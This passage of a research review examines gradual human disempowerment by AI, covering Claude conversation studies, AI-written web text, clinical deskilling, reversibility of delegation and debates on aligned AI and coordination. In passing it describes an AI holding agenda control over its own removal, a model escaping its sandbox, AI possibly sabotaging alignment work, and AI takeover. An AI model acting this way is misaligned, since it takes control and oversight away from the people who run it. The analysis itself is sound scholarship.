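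The true shares could be much higher, because Opus could find these cases only when users described the outcome in the same conversation. Some users came back to say that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me", while others may have regretted a message and never mentioned it. But many people who sent Claude's words unchanged may have been happy with them.

Users gave potentially disempowering conversations higher ratings than average, except when they seemed to have acted against their own values. Even people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs gave high ratings, and most still held those beliefs.

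Training AI models to earn high ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which is used in training to score answers by how much people would like them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Its choices were disempowering about as often as Claude's answers overall. Training this way would probably not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it.

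### Why the rate rose

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 per cent.

Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise probably doesn't fully explain it, because the increase took several months. A shift towards personal subjects doesn't explain it either, because the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

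Better models could also raise the share of rated conversations that are potentially disempowering, even if personal conversations stayed the same. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 40 are potentially disempowering and 300 are complaints about simple failures. If a better model prevents 200 of those failures, users rate only 800 conversations, and the same 40 make up 5 per cent of the total instead of 4.

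### Lost skills and deference

Sharma and colleagues don't count every lost skill or act of deference as disempowerment. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS device can still get where they want to go. Children reasonably defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to let someone else decide. If every lost skill or accepted piece of advice counted, the measure would rise with almost any useful technology.

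This is a sensible way to judge a single conversation, but it works less well for Oberman's driver, who follows an assistant's directions until unable to work out the route alone. While the directions are good, the driver is not situationally disempowered. If the assistant then starts choosing longer routes that pass a sponsor's shops, the driver is disempowered from that day, but lost the ability to notice such a change long before. The researchers make an exception for skills that people need to see the world accurately or act on their values. The driver's sense of direction turned out to be one of these skills, but nobody could have known that while the assistant was reliable.

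The same problem appears on a larger scale. If everyone handed all their decisions to AI systems that served them well, nobody would be situationally disempowered, yet people might have no way to take the decisions back. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without situational disempowerment. Low rates of situational disempowerment in Claude conversations are therefore weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

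The ratings also count some of the deference that the definition excludes. Under the instructions for Opus, a user who hands over many decisions in different areas of life has severe action distortion potential, even if the decisions suit them perfectly. It would be clearer to report separately how much people delegate and how often they seem to regret it.

### Reliance on AI companions

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace some human companionship because most people can't get unlimited patience and affection from others. In the Claude sample, about 4,150 conversations, or one in 360, showed moderate or severe attachment. Users most often treated Claude as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner. About 3,850 conversations showed moderate or severe reliance, and in roughly a quarter of these the user had no human support left or had rejected it.

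These figures probably understate how much people rely on AI companions. People use Claude mostly for practical tasks, and the sample leaves out dedicated companion apps such as Replika. Conversations with severe attachment could also run to more than 200 exchanges, so attached users make up a larger share of the time people spend with Claude than of the conversations.

General figures on chatbot use don't separate out the use of AI companions. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), reports that 24 per cent of US adults use chatbots daily, but this includes people who use them only for tasks such as spreadsheets. The figures also don't show whether companions make people lonelier or lonely people seek out companions. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of longer-term use, neither of which found a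 clear lasting benefit for well-being.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues compare culture to biological evolution. Ideas, customs and stories compete for followers, and the ones that spread best survive, whether or not they are good for people. But until now every idea has needed people to carry it, so very harmful ideas have tended to disappear along with the communities that adopted them. A sect that forbids its members to have children, for example, has to keep recruiting or it dies out.

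AI could remove this limit. If AI systems can write, recommend and respond to the sect's teachings, the teachings could keep spreading after the last member has died. AI could also test thousands of versions of a message and keep the most persuasive, leaving people less time to learn to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media.

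An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Even models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another, but people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney fascinating.

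In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson agrees that the need for human labour has kept culture within limits and that losing those limits is a risk. But he thinks people will still decide what succeeds, because they will have the money. AI may produce almost everything people read and watch, but it will have to produce what they want. He also argues that people who fall for harmful content will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. An ideology that called for humans to die would also have to overcome their instinct to stay alive.

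Davidson doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and he accepts that it gets much weaker if people lose their wealth. It also requires someone to notice the harm. The Claude users who acted on false beliefs mostly didn't notice it, though friends who saw them lose money or end relationships might have. This kind of correction works best when some people avoid the harm. If a whole country's beliefs drifted in the same direction, there would be no flourishing group for others to copy.

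### How much text AI writes

Kulveit and colleagues propose AI's share of widely consumed content as one indicator. The available studies mostly measure AI's share of published text instead, using software that detects typical AI wording.

Bestvater and colleagues sampled 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10 per cent. Many of the pages were older than ChatGPT, and among those dated after its release, the share was 35 per cent. Pew Research Center notes in its methodology that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date, and that these are not a random selection.

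*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and August 2026. It corrected for detector errors and found much higher figures. The best estimate for newspapers comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), which examined 186,000 articles.

| Text | Date | Share written or edited by AI |
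| --- | --- | --- |
| English web pages (Bestvater and colleagues) | July 2026 | 10% |
| The same, only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Web pages in all languages (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | 24% |
| English-only web pages (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| US newspaper articles | Summer 2025 | 9% |

### Detector errors

The two web studies used the same archive and the same main detector, Open Pangram, yet their estimates for English pages differ by a factor of three. This is partly because detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text as AI. The formula for estimating an AI's error rate from planted errors can correct for both mistakes.

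In the Pew study, Open Pangram falsely flagged about 1 per cent of the pages that dated from before ChatGPT. In Visokay and colleagues' tests, it detected about 72 per cent of English text written entirely by AI. Correcting for both rates raises Pew's 10 per cent to (10 − 1) / (72 − 1), or about 13 per cent, which is still far below 32.8 per cent.

The rest of the gap probably comes from how the studies counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. They also seem to have used a more sensitive setting, since Open Pangram flagged 4.5 per cent of their English-only pages from before 2022. A lightly edited page could therefore count as AI text in their study but as human text in Pew's. For English pages, a range of a tenth to a third, depending on what counts as AI text, is a fairer summary than either number.

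Correcting for detector errors matters even more for other pages. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of bilingual pages from before 2022, so an uncorrected count would have shown a lot of AI text years before ChatGPT. It caught only 36 per cent of AI text in languages other than English, which makes the estimate of 17 per cent for those pages much less certain. Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector, did better. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught 71 per cent of the same non-English AI text.

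Agreement between detectors can also be misleading. Pew checked Open Pangram against another commercial version, and the two agreed on 96 per cent of pages. But most pages are human-written, so two detectors that flagged pages at random, at the same rates as these two, would agree on about 90 per cent.

The growth in AI's share of web pages is clearer than the size of that share. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then.

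### What people read

Published text is a poor guide to what people read. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by the number and importance of the sites linking to them. AI text appeared on 27.5 per cent of pages in the lowest group, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, but on only 11.6 per cent in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union. This is roughly what Davidson would expect if readers prefer human writing, although links are an imprecise measure of readership. AI's share is also rising in the top group.

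Widely read publications also contain AI text, and readers often can't tell. Opinion pieces in the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times as likely to contain it as news articles in the same papers, and prominent public figures wrote many of them. Researchers examined 200 newspaper articles flagged for AI text by hand and found that 96.5 per cent of the authors hadn't disclosed using AI.

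The effect on quality is less clear. Newspaper articles flagged for AI use were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain made-up claims. However, Library Journal infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026) reports that Dolezal and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that AI text had reduced factual accuracy or variety of style across the web as a whole. Bestvater and colleagues found that the use of words typical of AI text, such as "delve" and "testament", has more than doubled since 2023.

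None of these studies measures whether AI has changed what anyone believes, and AI can influence even readers of human-written text. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that 60 per cent of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they read the AI summaries above search results. Someone who reads only the summary of a human-written article sees only the parts AI chose to include, but a count of AI-written pages would record that article as human-written. To measure this influence, researchers would need to record how much of what a sample of volunteers see on their screens comes from AI, including summaries and chatbot answers, and test whether the volunteers' beliefs change.

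## Judging whether the loss can still be reversed

Reversibility capacity is the skills, staff and institutions an organisation needs to return a task or decision from AI to people. Two organisations that have handed the same decisions to AI can differ greatly in this capacity. One may still have its staff do the work themselves one day a week, while the other may have let its staff go, cancelled the old software and left the AI system to report on its own performance.

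### A service that stops hiring

Suppose 100 trained caseworkers at a benefits office decide 600 claims a day, six each. An AI system then takes over the claims, and the office moves the caseworkers to enquiries and stops replacing those who leave. If 20 per cent of the remaining caseworkers leave each year, 80 are left after one year, 64 after two and 33 after five.

To take the work back, the office would have to train successors. Say that training takes two years, each experienced caseworker can train one person at a time, and nobody leaves in the meantime. The number of trained staff then doubles every two years:

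| Years without hiring | Trained caseworkers left | Years to get back to 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 51 | 2 |
| 5 | 33 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 8 |
| 15 | 4 | 10 |

Roughly every three years of delay halves the number of people who can teach, which adds another two-year round of training. Larger classes would shorten this, but two years is a realistic training time for some skilled work. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of trainees learning colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. The trainees needed 325 procedures to detect growths adequately in male patients and 539 in female patients. At five procedures a week, 539 takes just over two years.

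The table counts the 33 caseworkers left after five years as trained, which is optimistic because none of them has decided an ordinary claim since the AI took over.

### Running the service without AI

A timed exercise would show what the caseworkers can still do. They could decide copies of a day's claims without AI, while the AI's decisions still went out to the claimants. If they managed six each, they would get through 198 of the 600. That is enough if only 150 are urgent, but the other 402 would join a queue, which would grow to about 4,000 claims after ten working days. A two-week exercise is therefore much more informative than a one-day exercise. The office should also count errors and give staff no warning, because if they have a month to revise, the results show only what the office could do with a month's notice.

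Results from ordinary working days, with the AI switched on, are a poor guide to how well people would work without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask an AI for help in the middle phase. Their performance with its help overstated how well they did alone afterwards. When working alone later, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker puzzlers may have asked more often.

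*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had AI help with twelve fraction problems then solved fewer problems on their own than a control group did, and skipped more. Twelve problems are too few for people to forget fractions, so they had probably become less willing to make the effort. That unwillingness would also matter in an emergency, and an exercise could record it by counting the claims that staff set aside.

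An organisation has to know what it has delegated before it can test anything. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends keeping a register of every delegated task that records why it was delegated, how much autonomy the AI has and how well the AI has performed. It also recommends that teams be able to reassign any task to people without stigma, because organisations under pressure tend to keep delegating more.

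### The cost of removal, and who can order it

An office whose staff pass the exercise may still be unable to afford to switch back to caseworkers. Suppose an AI decision costs $2 and a caseworker's costs $40. Deciding 150,000 claims a year would then cost $300,000 with AI and $6 million with caseworkers. If the government cut the office's budget to $2 million once the AI was working, the office would need another $4 million a year to switch back, plus the cost of training.

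Other organisations may also have adapted, such as landlords who now expect to know within seconds whether a tenant will get housing benefit. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that technologies often become entrenched more because of coordination, sunk costs and routine than because they are better. American railways used more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War. Once they shared a standard, a company that returned to its old gauge would have cut itself off from the others. The benefits office could test whether it can still go back by returning one district to human work for three months each year and recording the full cost. If the cost rose from year to year, displacement would be getting harder to undo.

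The managers also have to be able to decide to return work to people. If the AI writes the performance reports and estimates the cost of replacing it, it has agenda control over its own removal, and in RAND's formal end state it could make that decision alone. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests measuring what share of a company's software changes AI tools initiate and how often people override them. These figures show how active the AI is, but not whether an order to remove it would take effect. Managers could test that by ordering one minor task returned to people, relying on figures that people had gathered separately, and timing the handover. The office would fail the test if carrying out the order required the AI's cooperation, for instance because only the AI could restore the caseworkers' access to the files.

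### Did AI make doctors worse at finding growths?

The best-known measurement of skill loss after AI adoption comes from a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths during colonoscopies, and used it for some procedures but not others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

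They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking for growths,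 which strongly affects how many they find.

The patients also differed, but one difference makes the drop harder to explain. More of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference should have raised the rate.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that two other measures did not significantly decline, which would be surprising if skill had really been lost. The objection is only half convincing, because one of them, the average number of adenomas found per procedure, fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. The study may have been too small to confirm that drop. The other measure, the number of advanced adenomas, which are the more dangerous kind, did not change.

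Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian trial looked at what happens after AI is gone. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after its removal. The trial counted the procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
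| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the tool was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the result is consistent with a lasting fall to about 23 per cent, but hardly with a larger one. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few procedures in the last phase, and they may have been improving with practice anyway, which could hide a loss.

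The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when their work without it was measured, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, because it comes from one study whose design allows other explanations. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, adds that the journal has since published a correction to the study. On this evidence, experienced doctors may get worse at working without AI while they are using it, but nobody has shown that the loss lasts after they stop.

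### Why better AI may need more practice

*Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out that checking pays less as AI becomes more reliable, because each check catches fewer errors. People may therefore stop using a skill long before they lose it. Bauer works out what share of cases, h, people would have to work through themselves to keep their skill constant:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

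Here γ is how fast skill fades, φ is how fast people learn and π is how often the AI fails. In Bauer's calibration, software developers need to work through 75 per cent of cases if the AI fails in 30 per cent of them. Radiologists, whose AI fails in 10 per cent, need to work through 92 per cent. An employer that followed this rule would save very little work by using AI.

The result depends on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. A radiologist presumably also learns from scans that the AI reads correctly, in which case less practice would be enough. If failures matter most, planted errors would help maintain the skill as well as measure it.

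### Combining the indicators

Suppose a government scores its agencies from 0 to 100 on staff skills, staff numbers, funding for a return to human work, and people's authority to order that return. An agency that scores 80 on all four has the same average as one that scores 100 on the first three and 20 on authority, even though the second may have all the skilled staff it needs and nobody who can tell them to start.

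Other formulas treat the weak score differently. The geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives 80 for the even agency and 67 for the uneven one. Taking the lowest score gives 80 and 20. The lowest score makes most sense when an agency needs all four things, but it can miss declines in the other scores. If skills at the uneven agency fell from 100 to 30, its result would still be 20. Publishing all four scores and using the lowest as an alarm would be safer.

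Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues face the same problem in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, where they are designing an index of who has power over AI. They follow a ten-step handbook on composite indicators from the OECD and the Joint Research Centre. The steps begin with a theory of what is being measured and include testing how much the result depends on choices such as weights. So far they have completed only the theory.

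Kim and colleagues' index would compare actors in pairs. For a technology company and a university, it would record the company's resources, such as money and computing power, and its means of using them, such as funding research. It would also record which of the university's actions the company can affect, by how much, and what each side gives up when it does. They think a single score for a company's total power would be futile, because a company can have a lot of power over a university and little over a government. They recommend choosing the indicators through repeated rounds of anonymous expert surveys, so that participants from industry don't dominate those from civil society.

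The index compares the power of four kinds of actors in AI: technology companies, governments, academia and civil society. Because it defines power as a relation among human actors, it is better suited to studying the concentration of power than the loss of influence by people in general. If a company's directors gradually lost control to their own AI systems, the index could still show the company becoming more powerful.

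### Policy myopia

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a government could lose the ability to reverse course without deciding to. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower, less visible dangers. AI systems that select information for the attention it attracts would make this worse. Institutions would start to see human deliberation as a wasteful delay and bypass it. Their experts would leave or spend their time on emergencies, and eventually officials would lack the knowledge to challenge the AI's recommendations, even though elections and budget votes would continue.

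The formal model follows human decision-making capacity, C, from one year to the next:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − αU)

D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate, and U is 1 if people leave their capacity unused and 0 if they use it. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An institution that delegates every decision and leaves its capacity unused therefore loses 17 per cent of that capacity each year.

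Nothing in this equation can make capacity grow, so the decline is an assumption. The point of no return is also an assumption, and the paper doesn't give its value. At 17 per cent a year, capacity falls to a half in about four years, a tenth in about twelve and a twentieth in about sixteen. The central estimate, that institutions become unable to recover after 15 to 20 years, therefore depends on a threshold that readers can't check. The paper also doesn't specify the formula that makes delegation increase as capacity falls.

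Sahoo derives how the timing changes with the assumed rates. The point of no return comes after 40 to 50 years if erosion is slow and after 8 to 12 if it is fast. Capacity that can only shrink will reach any threshold above zero if the erosion continues, so every version reaches the point of no return, though Sahoo treats this as a sign of robustness. In the simulations, a register for challenging AI decisions postpones the point from about 18 years to 25, and protected budgets for long-term work postpone it to 38. A full set of reforms lets capacity recover, which is impossible under the published equation.

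The evidence for the rates is also weak. One source for the decay of skills is a paper on short-term memory, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. In Sahoo's historical test, US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. This fits the idea that crises crowd out prevention, but it is little evidence about AI, which was not making these decisions. The model is more useful as a source of warning signs, such as officials challenging AI recommendations less often and prevention experts leaving their jobs sooner.

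### Why would people put up with it?

Sahoo's model does not include people striking, suing or voting for a party that promises to stop the displacement. *Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, finds the same gap in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh. It argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that could slow or reverse the process.

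Jedlička proposes several social mechanisms that could do this. People act on what they believe a technology will do to them, and shared grievances can become organised movements. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters have already bargained over AI and gone on strike. The workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Countries would also respond differently, so a single worldwide slide is less likely than a mixture of adoption, restriction and conflict.

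The "social singularity" of the title is a political upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI cause before the AI arrives. A prediction of disempowerment could then fail to come true because it alarmed enough people.

The best available reply is that Kulveit and colleagues' argument can still hold if people resist, as long as their resistance fails. The critique itself grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that governments which suppress a revolt can delay change for decades. It also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that corrected earlier mistakes may not be as lucky with AI that is cleverer than they are. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could strengthen the security forces enough to hold off a revolution.

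Displacement also removes the leverage people need to resist it. In the first year, the benefits office's 100 caseworkers could have seriously delayed the change by refusing to hand over their files. After ten years, a strike by the remaining 11 would hardly be noticeable, and a law requiring human decisions would leave claimants waiting for years.

This reply is much weaker against resistance that starts while employers and governments still need people. So the disagreement is largely about whether people will organise soon enough, which neither side has measured. Researchers could follow cases in which a strike, lawsuit or ban stopped an organisation from using AI, and check a few years later whether people were doing the work again.

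### What would justify a threshold

A threshold would be a level of delegation beyond which recovery suddenly becomes much harder. A steady decline is not enough to show that one exists. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that people's unaided performance holds up until they have delegated a critical amount, then drops sharply. It says that a strictly linear decline would refute this prediction.

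Suppose four groups of similar offices use AI for one, two, three and four years, then switch it off. Recovery times of 2, 4, 6 and 8 weeks would show no sign of a threshold, but 2, 4, 6 and 40 weeks could mean there is one between the third and fourth years. Researchers should assign offices to the groups at random, because weak offices might otherwise choose to delegate more. Other researchers would then have to find a jump in recovery time at a similar point in new organisations. Nobody has run such an experiment. The Norwegian trial did remove the AI, but it found no lasting loss, so its results can't be used to locate a threshold.

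Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, do offer a number. Unlike Sahoo, they include relearning:

change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human capability, D is the share of work people delegate, and α and β set the speed of learning and forgetting. People learn only from the work they still do. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets them relearn a skill from nothing. If the AI were gone, people at half of full capability would improve about 25 times as fast as people with none, so the near-irreversible collapse that the paper reports depends heavily on the value chosen for ε.

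In the paper's simulations, human capability stays above 0.80 until AI reaches 0.80 of expert performance, then falls to 0.59 when AI reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. But by the paper's comparison of test scores, GPT-4 had reached 0.86 in March 2023, and no general collapse of professional skill has followed. People could be losing their skills too slowly for a collapse to show yet, but that would also make the threshold hard to test. Relying on the disputed Polish study, the model estimates that endoscopists forget about forty times as fast as airline pilots, so a single threshold for all skilled work is unlikely.

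Park and colleagues make a more testable prediction about recovery. After the AI is removed, people who have lost only some of their skill should regain it, while people whose skill has fallen below a certain point should stay below it. Ordinary models of skill decay predict that both groups recover.

An organisation can set a minimum number of practised staff for itself without knowing where any such point lies. The benefits office has to decide 150 urgent claims a day, which takes 25 practised caseworkers. If its AI supplier can withdraw the service at a year's notice and training takes two years, the office can't wait for that notice before it starts training people. Without hiring, it would drop below 25 caseworkers in the seventh year.

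## Whether displacement can stay under human control

The benefits office can keep 25 caseworkers in practice because its managers set the staffing and no rival can take its claimants. A company with competitors, or a country with a hostile neighbour, is less free to keep people doing work that AI does faster. Writers on gradual disempowerment disagree about whether people under that pressure could hand most of their work to AI and still be in charge, and much of the disagreement is about what would happen if alignment succeeded.

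### When every AI system obeys

Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions won't be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a newsletter essay about their paper, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that solving alignment is only the first phase. In the second, people must find a way to keep control of the future when AI is better than they are at nearly everything.

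He imagines a world in which everyone has a superintelligent AI that obeys only its owner. Suppose two shipping companies each have one. The first owner approves every contract herself, which takes an hour each time. The second tells his AI to make as much money as it can and leaves it alone. If customers' offers expire after ten minutes, the first owner loses all of them until she copies her rival or closes. Either way, no person chooses the contracts any more, even though no AI has disobeyed, misunderstood an instruction or plotted with another.

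The economist Tyler Cowen, in a response Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that humans were ever in control. He also thinks AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude against people, and expects checks and balances to last. Mowshowitz answers that his scenario doesn't need collusion. No single group has ever steered history, but institutions that failed people badly enough broke down, because they needed people to work and fight. Rivalry among AI systems would not protect people in the same way, just as rivalry among humans does little to protect monkeys.

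The shipping example is convincing about who makes the individual choices, but less so about what the owners can demand in return. The first owner could copy her rival and still tell her AI to pay her the profits, keep ships out of a war zone and stop when she says so. Mowshowitz needs to explain why owners would be unable to set such conditions, or would stop caring whether the AI met them.

### The case for handing over

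In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. He accepts that most citizens could lose influence once governments no longer need their work. But he can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would lose their positions if researchers had solved alignment. Those leaders would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them of a coming disaster.

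He asks for concrete examples, such as a strong incentive to stop producing food. Anyone who gave one would also have to show that the incentive was stronger than the opposing forces of aligned AI, people's wealth and their formal authority.

Whether a few dozen people hold all the power or no person does may matter little to an ordinary citizen, but the remedies differ. People can try to replace, sue or bargain with a small ruling group, and a law that spreads ownership of AI companies would weaken the group. These measures would help little if the rulers had no control over the systems they relied on.

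Davidson also disputes that handing over decisions is bad in itself. He argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge of complex matters to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Suppose a town council wants ambulances to arrive sooner. The average wait is 14 minutes when councillors decide where to station them and 8 minutes when an aligned AI system decides, and the shorter wait saves lives. The councillors make fewer decisions but get more of what they wanted, so in Davidson's terms their effective control has increased.

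### Aligned to whom?

One of the paper's authors replied to Davidson that an institution's AI will serve the institution, whoever is nominally in charge. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. Today's king has neither power, although the authority still bears his title.

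The same question of whom AI systems serve applies to a government's systems. If they served the state in general, ministers might come to approve whatever the systems proposed. If they served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would presumably fight. Davidson responds by asking why ministers wouldn't see the problem coming and change the systems' goals, and why an AI aligned to the state would ignore the state's formal purposes, which include protecting its people.

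Another commenter points out that kings noticed when they were losing power. Parliament's side executed Charles I and later drove out James II, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers partly because they knew what had happened to these kings. Their history is therefore poor evidence that rulers would lose power quietly. An openly violent transfer of power is closer to the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues contrast with their own scenario.

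### How quickly organisations can hand over

All of this could take much longer than Mowshowitz expects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations can change will limit how fast society does. They criticise many AI executives, and some of the industry's harshest critics, for assuming that superintelligence would simply remove these limits.

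Narayanan and Kapoor use medicine as an example. Suppose finding a new drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. If AI could find drugs instantly, the wait for patients would only fall from twelve years to eight. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argues that in safety-critical areas, adoption lags decades behind invention.

The lag protects people only while it lasts, and the same writers want to shorten some of it, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. Clinical trials are slow partly because doctors, patients and regulators each have to agree, so speeding trials up can mean asking fewer of them. The lag is also much shorter where no regulator has to approve a change. An advertising agency can hand its campaigns over to AI in an afternoon, while a hospital may need years before it can let AI prescribe drugs.

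Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. If the gap persists, people will keep the work of setting goals and judging results. But results like this become outdated quickly, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. A slow handover could also go as far as a fast one. If they are right, the main benefit is time to respond, and how useful that time is depends on whether anyone could stop the process.

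### Whether a few leaders could stop

Davidson thinks stopping would be fairly easy if AI were aligned, because only a few states and companies lead in AI. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain than in a single encounter.

Suppose two AI companies agree not to hand over a dangerous amount of control. While both keep the agreement, each earns 3 a year. A company that secretly breaks it earns 5 a year until the other finds out, and from then on both race and earn 1. How tempting it is to cheat depends on how much the companies care about the future:

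| How much next year's earnings count, compared with this year's | Cheating pays if it stays hidden for at least |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 7 years |
| 70% | 2 years |

Patient companies under reasonable inspections should therefore keep the agreement, unless cheating would give them a permanent hidden lead. A company that could earn 5 a year forever by cheating would gain from it however patient it was, and a country that expected AI to decide a war might think it was in this position.

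An agreement is also more likely to fail when it has more participants. If each independently has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it, an agreement among three fails 14 per cent of the time and one among twenty fails 64 per cent. Davidson expects power to be concentrated enough to keep the number of participants small. That makes an agreement easier to reach, but the agreement then relies on the concentration of power that he considers a danger in its own right.

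Mowshowitz asks how people who can't agree to pause the development of AI could agree to limit its use, which involves every firm and government. One of Kulveit's co-authors adds that there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperation, so the parties can fail to agree even when an agreement would benefit all of them. A ruler might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power followed by an AI takeover, and each ruler who accepted would put pressure on the rest.

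Events in 2026 give some support to both sides. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI was pausing its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in September that he might seek a voluntary pause with rival companies, but noted that agreement might be difficult. So a leading company can pause training on its own, at least briefly. But OpenAI did so because of a visible accident, and gradual displacement may never produce one.

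### Whether partly aligned AI would stay that way

Severely misaligned AI would probably try to seize power, and well-aligned AI would help people avoid losing it. Gradual disempowerment is therefore most distinct as a risk if AI stays between these extremes, for example if it is honest about anything people can check and slightly self-serving about everything else.

Davidson doubts that this middle state would last. Companies could have millions of AI systems work on alignment for years, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If the systems were aligned enough to make progress, each generation would help to align the next. If they made no progress, they might be sabotaging the work, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. Or they might be doing the work badly without hiding anything, but he thinks people would probably notice that.

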